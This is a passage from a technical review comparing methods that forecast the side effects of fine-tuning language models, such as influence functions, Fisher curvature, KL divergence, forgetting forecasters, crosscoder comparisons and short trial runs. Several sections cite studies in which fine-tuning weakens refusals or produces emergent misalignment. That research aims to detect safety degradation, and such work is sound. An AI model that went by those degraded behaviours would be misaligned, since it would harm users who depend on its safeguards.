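Influence functions are a harder test because they have to guess the update as well as its effect. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* removed one random training example at a time from small networks that classify handwritten digits. It compared the predicted change in test loss with the results of three kinds of training:

- Retraining from scratch without the example gave correlations between −0.55 and 0.45 across five networks.
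- Continuing from the finished weights without the example gave correlations between −0.28 and 0.51.
- Training to undo the example, while penalizing changes to the outputs on the original data and movement of the weights, gave correlations between 0.81 and 0.99.

The paper calls the result of the penalized training the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF, and concludes that influence functions estimate it accurately, though people usually want to estimate something else. Influence functions match continued training poorly partly because the extra steps change the model whether or not the example is included. The paper treats these changes as a nuisance, which is reasonable when the aim is to isolate one example's effect, but a forecast of the effects of fine-tuning has to include them.

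The local approximation's error was small when the paper removed one example but rose sharply as the paper removed more data. Fine-tuning on thousands of new examples is closer to removing a lot of data than to removing one example.

Recent work has largely accepted the change of question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, says that influence functions in their original form perform poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as a remedy. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), which estimates the influence of groups of examples, checks its estimates against the PBRF rather than the actual training objective. This check can show that the linear approximation is good, but not that ordinary training behaves like the PBRF. Hong and colleagues checked their predictions against thousands of real retrainings, but only for tiny digit classifiers.

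Influence functions are also better suited to ranking training examples by their effect on one behavior, for instance to find mislabeled data, than to ranking behaviors by how much one dataset affects them. As with EWC's penalty, an error in the scale of all the estimates for one behavior doesn't change how the examples rank, but it can change how that behavior ranks against others.

### From single edits to reinforcement learning

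The quadratic form works best for single edits, because they usually change few layers. It can become less reliable as edits accumulate. The forecast damage from a thousand equal edits is a thousand times that of one edit if they point in unrelated directions, but a million times if they all point the same way. In the second case, the total update may be far outside the range where the forecast works.

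With LoRA, the weights don't necessarily stay much closer to their starting values than with full fine-tuning. Li and colleagues found that they moved by up to 0.19% of their length, compared with 0.25% for full fine-tuning. The RoBERTa results suggest that the linear approximation can already be poor by the end of an ordinary LoRA run, so a forecaster should check it on each model rather than assume that a low rank makes it accurate.

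For full fine-tuning, the quadratic forecast of the loss on general text is reasonable at a low learning rate and usually too high at higher rates. For strongly trained refusal, the forecast can be too low, as in the model that starts at 0.999. A ranking that includes both kinds of behavior is therefore unreliable unless the developer runs the scaling check on each behavior.

Long reinforcement learning runs are the least certain case. Watts and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, preference training, or adapters such as LoRA. Some runs penalize the KL divergence from the original model, which makes them resemble the PBRF and might help influence functions work better, provided the penalty also covers text outside the training prompts. Without such a penalty, the most plausible approach is to forecast in stages, measuring the slope and curvature again at each checkpoint, though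 the developer could also test the model directly at those points.

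## Other predictors compared with curvature

A developer can also try to predict side effects without a curvature matrix, using changes in the model's outputs, records of past forgetting, the training data or a short trial run. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) most directly compared curvature with one of these alternatives. To learn why reinforcement learning (RL) causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they looked for a measure of change that would predict forgetting under both.

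### A contest on two image tasks

Most of the evidence comes from a three-layer network with about half a million weights. Shenfeld and colleagues first trained it on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 images of clothing. For digits, any label with the same parity as the digit counted as correct. They then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing.

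Many labelings are correct, so the same task could be taught in different ways. One version of SFT labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, and another used two labels for each parity. In RL, the network generated its own labels and received a reward when the parity was right. The experiment covered five methods and many learning rates, and produced about 500 results per method, some of them from different stages of the same run.

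The table shows how well some of the measures predicted forgetting. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted quadratic curve accounts for.

| Measure of change | Data it uses | R² |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original model to the fine-tuned one | New task | 0.96 |
| KL divergence in the reverse direction | New task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | New task | 0.80 |
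| Weight change, weighted by the Fisher matrix | Old task | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | None | 0.58 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values (L1) | None | 0.34 |

The Fisher-weighted distance did better than the plain L1 distance but no better than the spectral norm (the largest singular value of the weight change), which requires no data.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the role of KL in forgetting by changing the training labels. For each digit, they computed the distribution over correct labels that was closest to the original network's probabilities. If the network gave an even digit a probability of 0.3 for label 0 and 0.2 for label 4, with the rest on odd labels, the new label would be 0 in 60% of cases and 4 in 40%. SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than RL, which is stronger evidence for the role of KL than a correlation alone.

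The evidence for language models is weaker. The paper reports an experiment that trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion weights on math, science questions and tool use, and measured forgetting on six general benchmarks. KL divergence on the new task predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71. The paper attributes the weaker fit to noise in the estimates, and it reports the comparison with the Fisher-weighted distance only for the small network.

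Even with a perfect fit, this KL would not give a developer the forecast described at the start, because it can't be measured until a fine-tuned model exists and it is a single number for the whole run. The comparison tested how well each predictor identified which of many runs would most damage one old task, whereas a forecaster would use curvature mainly to find out which of many behaviors one run will damage most.

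Part of the KL is predictable before training if the new task has right and wrong answers. Suppose the original model answers a question correctly with probability p. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, among models that always answer correctly, the one closest to the original scales up its probabilities for the correct answers by the same factor so that they add to 1. The reverse KL is −log p, which is 0.69 if the original model succeeds half the time and 4.6 if it succeeds 1% of the time. This is a lower limit on the total change, because RL converges to the closest solution only under conditions that neural networks don't generally meet, and SFT can end up much farther away.

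### Why the other task's curvature might win

For a small update Δ, the KL on the new task is approximately ½ΔᵀF_newΔ, where F_new is the Fisher matrix for the new task's inputs. The Fisher-weighted distance uses ΔᵀF_oldΔ, where F_old is the old task's Fisher matrix. Both measures use curvature, so the KL's better predictions don't refute curvature forecasts in general. They do leave unexplained why the new task's matrix predicts damage to the old task better than the old task's own matrix.

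One likely reason is that Shenfeld and colleagues measured the exact KL, which includes everything a quadratic form leaves out. The quadratic form is also probably less accurate on the old task, clothing, than on the new one, digits. On digits, the network gives each of five correct labels a probability of roughly 0.2. If training raises one of these to 0.96 and lowers the other four to 0.01, the exact KL is 2.08, and a quadratic forecast from the changes in the logits gives 1.67. On clothing, the network probably gave nearly all the probability to one label for each image it had trained on. The curvature would then be close to zero, and the forecast could be far too low, as it is for strongly trained refusal.

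The Fisher matrix may also have been a crude approximation. The paper doesn't specify its form, but "Fisher-weighted" suggests a diagonal matrix, since the full matrix for this network would take up more than a terabyte. If so, the missing interactions between weights could account for part of the gap.

The two tasks also share ten outputs, which stand for digits in one task and types of clothing in the other. An SFT run that labels every digit 0 or 1 lowers the other eight outputs, which the network needs to recognize eight types of clothing. The KL on digits measures this change directly. It would be a much poorer predictor of damage to an ability that depends on other parts of the network. For example, suppose the new task has a curvature of 10 along each of two weights, while an old task has a curvature of 10 along the first and 1 along the second. Moving either weight by 0.1 gives a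 new-task KL of 0.05, but the damage to the old task is 0.05 for the first weight and 0.005 for the second.

Shenfeld and colleagues do not report the exact KL on clothing images or the quadratic form ½ΔᵀF_newΔ on digits. Measuring both on the same runs would help to separate these explanations. If the exact KL on clothing predicted forgetting about as well as the KL on digits did, and the quadratic form did much worse, the approximation would be at fault.

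### When the new task is a poor guide

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that the KL on the new task can serve as a proxy for forgetting only when the new and old data are similar. They trained vision-language models on a sequence of five recent reasoning tasks, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. Standard RL caused substantial forgetting of the earlier tasks. Penalizing the KL on the current task did not reduce this forgetting and made new tasks harder to learn.

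They also prove a limit on forgetting that uses the KL on the old task:

change in average reward ≤ B√(H × KL_old / 2)

B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of a response in tokens, and KL_old is the average KL per token when the original model responds to the old task's prompts. The proof has three steps. The average reward can change by at most B times the total variation distance between the two models' responses. That distance is at most the square root of half the KL between the models' responses. The KL for a whole response is the sum of the KLs for its tokens.

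The limit is too loose to use as a forecast. With rewards between 0 and 1 and responses of 1,000 tokens, a KL of 0.0001 per token allows the success rate to fall by 22 points, and a KL of 0.001 allows 71 points. But it identifies KL_old as the relevant quantity, which Luo and colleagues then expand into ½ΔᵀF_oldΔ plus a third-order remainder. Their objection to the new-task KL thus leads back to the old task's curvature. Their training method doesn't test that curvature, because it avoids computing it and instead protects the weights that moved farthest while the model was learning earlier tasks. Ranking weights by movement gives the same order as ranking them by the Fisher diagonal only under fairly strong assumptions.

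In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) checked the link between KL and forgetting in 18 runs covering two small language models, three new tasks and three training methods. The correlation between the new-task KL and the average drop in other abilities was 0.52. A straight-line fit therefore has an R² of only 0.27, which isn't strictly comparable with the 0.71 for a quadratic curve.

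RL had both the smallest KL and the smallest drop for every model and task, so KL correctly predicted which method would cause the least forgetting. But it was a poor predictor when comparing two kinds of SFT, one using a larger model's responses and the other using the original model's own correct responses. In four of the six comparisons, the run with the larger KL forgot less.

Some of the weakness comes from pooling tasks, because the size of the KL depends heavily on the new task. SFT on an arithmetic puzzle gave a Llama model a KL of 1,255 and lowered its score on other tasks by 24 points. SFT on exam questions instead gave it a KL of only 48, but lowered its score by 29 points. A developer could therefore use the KL to compare RL with SFT on one dataset, but not to compare the risks of two different datasets.

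The training method, which the developer knows in advance, is a good predictor by itself. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same exam questions with each method, SFT lowered its scores on other tasks by 38.5 points on average, while RL raised them by 0.2. Their ablations suggest that the difference comes from training on responses generated by the current model rather than from the KL penalty in RL. Even SFT caused little forgetting when the model generated new responses at the start of each epoch.

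### Learning from past forgetting

Jin and Ren, whose fragility rule has served as a baseline throughout, also trained two forecasters on records of past forgetting. They corrected one mistake at a time in BART0 (400 million weights) and FLAN-T5 (780 million), then recorded which of 3,600 older examples each model got wrong afterwards. Typically only 1% to 10% of the older examples were forgotten, so a forecaster could be right most of the time by always predicting no forgetting. They therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted cases that are real with the share of real cases that were predicted.

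One forecaster predicts side effects from changes in the logits. It learns how much of a logit change on one example carries over to another. When FLAN-T5 learned the correct answer to a question about public relations, its logits for "not" and "duplicates" on that question fell by 3.4 and 3.8. Neither word was a plausible answer there, so the fall did no harm. On a question about losing weight, the same two logits fell by only 0.26 and 0.40, but this reversed their order and changed the answer. The forecaster needs the updated model's logits for the newly learned example, so it can't make predictions before the update.

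The other forecaster converts each example into a vector and predicts forgetting from the inner product of two vectors, plus a term for how often the older example was forgotten. Once trained, it can make predictions before the correction because it needs no information about the update. The table gives the F1 scores when the researchers trained all the weights. The last column covers corrections from kinds of task the forecaster was not trained on.

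| Forecaster | BART0 | FLAN-T5 | BART0, new kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past frequency of forgetting | 55.8 | 48.4 | 46.2 |
| Logit changes | 57.2 | 40.9 | 30.6 |
| Learned vectors | 67.2 | 51.5 | 50.1 |
| Learned vectors, without the frequency term | 66.5 | 50.4 | 34.9 |

The logit forecaster slightly beat the frequency rule on BART0 and lost to it on FLAN-T5. Jin and Ren think their simplified formula couldn't capture how logit changes spread in FLAN-T5. The learned vectors did better on both models, but on new kinds of tasks they beat the frequency rule only when the frequency term was included, so much of what carried over to unfamiliar updates was knowledge of which examples are fragile.

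The forecasts were still useful for choosing which older examples to replay during training. After a sequence of corrections without any replay, BART0 lost 9.3% of its accuracy on older examples. Replaying random older examples reduced the drop to 5.8%, choosing them with the frequency rule reduced it to 4.6%, and choosing them with the learned vectors reduced it to 1.6%. Replaying the examples that the model actually forgot reduced it to 0.9%.

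In a follow-up, *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, Jin and Ren (2024) looked for patterns across whole fine-tuning runs. They trained OLMo models on 85 tasks, one at a time, and measured the rise in loss on about 140,000 documents. The results form a table with a row for each task and a column for each document. The simplest pattern predicts each rise in loss by multiplying a strength assigned to the task by a fragility assigned to the document. This rank-1 pattern alone accounted for more than half of the variation. Adding two more patterns of the same form raised R² to at least 0.69.

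The rank-1 pattern is a demanding baseline for curvature. It ranks the documents in the same order for every task, so any method that depends on the particular dataset has to explain the variation that remains. More variation may remain in better models, though. With three patterns, R² was above 0.88 for the older Pythia and MPT models but about 0.65 for the newer OLMo2.

The slope predicted forgetting very poorly in the same experiments. Jin and Ren took the inner product of each document's gradient with the finished weight change, which is the term h·Δ that the quadratic forecast leaves out. Its correlation with the measured forgetting in a 1-billion-weight OLMo model was −0.003. The similarity between the gradients of the task and the document did little better, at 0.06, although GradSim, the same kind of measure, had worked well for some edits to facts. These results show that knowing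 the update and the slope is not enough to predict forgetting, but they don't show whether adding the curvature term would help, because Jin and Ren didn't test it.

To predict what a model will forget when trained on a new task, Jin and Ren borrowed a technique from recommendation systems. They measure forgetting on 30 randomly chosen examples, find earlier tasks with similar results on those examples, and use the forgetting seen in those tasks to predict the rest. The best F1 score was 58.2, compared with 6.4 for random guessing. The 30 measurements require first training the model on the new task, though a few steps may be enough.

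### Scoring the training data

Forecasts can use the training data, which are available before any update. Wang and colleagues tracked how fine-tuning moves the weights along a danger direction, and used that direction to score individual examples. The score estimates whether training on an example would move the weights more toward a harmful model or a safer one. Like the Overlap Score, it covers only safety, but it can be computed without the finished update.

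They tested the score by dividing ordinary instructions into five groups from high to low predicted risk, then training a separate copy of a model on each group. In 10 of 12 settings, the share of harmful requests that the copies answered fell in exactly the predicted order. In any one setting, this would happen by chance once in 120 tries. In the clearest case, the share was 79.8% for the copy trained on the highest-risk group and 4.7% for the copy trained on the lowest-risk group.

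A much simpler baseline, a reward model that rates the safety of each example's text, ranked all the groups correctly in only one of six settings. But the average difference between its riskiest and safest groups was 43.8 points, close to the drift score's 49.9. The drift score is therefore better mainly at ordering the intermediate groups. The drift score requires two earlier fine-tuning runs to define the safe and harmful directions, and forecasting effects on arithmetic or honesty would presumably require similar runs for each.

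A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that separates responses showing a character trait, such as flattery, from responses without it. If the responses in a dataset lie farther along this direction than the model's own responses to the same prompts, training on them should strengthen the trait. This forecast can be made before training, and it indicates whether the trait will strengthen or weaken, which the Fisher matrix can't do. However, someone has to name the trait first.

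Activations can also indicate which prompts are at risk. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* recorded the original model's activations for each test prompt and used a regression to predict how well aligned the model's answer would be after narrow, harmful fine-tuning. R² was between 0.22 and 0.52, depending on the data and the test. The activations come from before fine-tuning, but the regression is fitted to the fine-tuned models' scores, so to make a forecast, a developer would have to fit it on earlier runs and hope that it carried over to a new dataset.

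### Comparing the models after training

Most of these methods need a list of behaviors or examples. *Reviving Your MNEME* avoids this by comparing the original and fine-tuned models on general text. The method, MNEME, has four steps:

1. Run about 200 million tokens through both models and record the activations at one middle layer.
2. Train a small network, called a crosscoder, to describe both sets of activations with the same 100,000 or so features, only a few of which are active at a time.
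3. Find the features that became stronger or weaker after fine-tuning.
4. Have a language model describe each of these features and sort the descriptions into subjects, such as chemistry or religion.

The researchers compared the subjects MNEME identified with those in which the model's exam scores had dropped. For three models that had unlearned weapons knowledge, MNEME classified 92% to 98% of the subjects correctly. For a model trained to write insecure code, MNEME's accuracy was 92.2%, but it found only 63% of the subjects whose scores had dropped. Accuracy looks high in such a test partly because most subjects are unaffected.

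The results for harmful behavior are harder to interpret. The main results give 68.2% accuracy for emergent misalignment, while the introduction gives 50%. With a precision of 100% and a recall of 68.2%, the accuracy can be 68.2% only if every case in the test was a real side effect. A method that flagged every case would therefore have scored 100%. The test measures how many harmful changes MNEME misses, but not how often it gives false alarms.

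One baseline was a plain guess by GPT-4o. For fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, GPT-4o scored 94.1% and MNEME 92.9%, probably because GPT-4o had already learned that such training can weaken refusals. For emergent misalignment, GPT-4o scored only 27.9%. Asking a language model takes almost no computation and can be done before training, but it is probably most accurate for side effects that published work has already described.

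### Training a model to predict itself

A more ambitious approach trains a model to predict its own behavior after fine-tuning. The prompt contains a sample from a fine-tuning dataset and an unrelated question, and the model learns to give the answer it would give after fine-tuning on that dataset. The model needs this training because seeing examples in a prompt doesn't always have the same effect as fine-tuning on them. Emergent misalignment, for instance, appears after fine-tuning on harmful examples but not when the same examples are in the prompt.

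Researchers have to fine-tune many copies of the model and collect their answers to create the training data. One set of experiments used 100 kinds of slightly harmful advice and held out half of them for testing. A Qwen model with 4 billion weights learned to predict how harmful its answers would become, and its predictions were more accurate than those of simple baselines. A model with half a billion weights failed. For that smaller model, a baseline that ignored the fine-tuning data and used only the average result for each kind of question was nearly perfect, so general fragility again accounted for most of the outcome.

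This approach can predict both the content of an answer and the direction of a change. But it has succeeded so far on fairly predictable effects, such as harmful career advice leading to harmful financial advice. The experimenters couldn't reproduce truly surprising side effects in models with up to 14 billion weights, so they couldn't test the approach on them.

### A short trial run

The simplest alternative to curvature is to start the fine-tuning, stop early and test the model broadly. *TuneAhead* combines a short run with statistics about the dataset to predict performance on the intended task. Across 370 held-out runs of a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, 95.1% of its predictions were within 3 points of the final score, and the typical error was 1.47 points. It did better than extrapolating from the early part of a run. However, it was trained on hundreds of completed runs, and extending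 it to side effects would require measuring each behavior before and after fine-tuning.

A trial run reflects the effects of the slope, the optimizer's adjustments and any bending of the path, all of which a curvature forecast can get wrong. It also shows whether a behavior is improving or deteriorating. Extrapolating to the full run is the hard part. If the loss on arithmetic has risen by 0.004 after a tenth of the training, the total rise will be 0.04 if damage grows in proportion to training, but 0.4 if it grows with the square of training.

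An earlier measurement can distinguish these cases. If the rise halfway through the trial was 0.002, growth has been proportional so far, and if it was 0.001, growth has been quadratic. The developer should measure loss, since such small changes would rarely alter a benchmark score. But the pattern may not last. Refusal in Llama and Qwen 2.5 collapsed early enough for a short trial to reveal it, but in the longer Qwen3 run, the safety score fell sharply only later.

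Curvature forecasts made from the trial's update would be worth adding only if they ranked behaviors better than the losses already measured in the trial.

The scores in the table below come from different tests and are not directly comparable.

| Predictor | What it needs | Available before training? | Names behaviors? | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher-weighted weight change (Shenfeld and colleagues) | Finished update, examples of old behavior | No | Can give a separate forecast for each | R² of 0.58 in a small image network |
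| New-task KL (Shenfeld and colleagues) | Fine-tuned model, new-task prompts | No | No | R² of 0.96 in the small network, 0.71 in language models |
| Past frequency of forgetting (Jin and Ren) | Results of earlier updates | Yes | Individual examples | F1 of 55.8 with full fine-tuning |
| Logit changes (Jin and Ren) | Results of earlier updates, new logits for the learned example | No | Individual examples | F1 of 57.2 with full fine-tuning |
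| Learned vectors (Jin and Ren) | Results of earlier updates | Yes | Individual examples | F1 of 67.2 with full fine-tuning |
| Low-rank patterns (Jin and Ren) | Many earlier runs, 30 measurements from the new one | After a few steps at the earliest | Individual examples | F1 of 58.2 |
| Sample-level drift (Wang and colleagues) | Earlier runs on safe and harmful data | Yes | No, safety only | Correct order in 10 of 12 settings |
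| Original activations (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*) | Scores from fine-tuned models to fit the regression | Only if the regression carries over to new data | Individual prompts | R² of 0.52 |
| Crosscoder features (*Reviving Your MNEME*) | Both models, general text | No | Yes, without a list | 98% accuracy after unlearning |
| Guess by GPT-4o (*Reviving Your MNEME*) | Description of the fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | 94.1% on one well-known side effect |
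| Self-prediction | Answers from many fine-tuned copies | Yes | Yes, for any question asked | Beat simple baselines with 4 billion weights |
| Short trial run with broad tests | Part of the run, a test for each behavior | No, but early in training | Yes, those tested | For the intended task only, 95.1% of predictions within 3 points (*TuneAhead*) |
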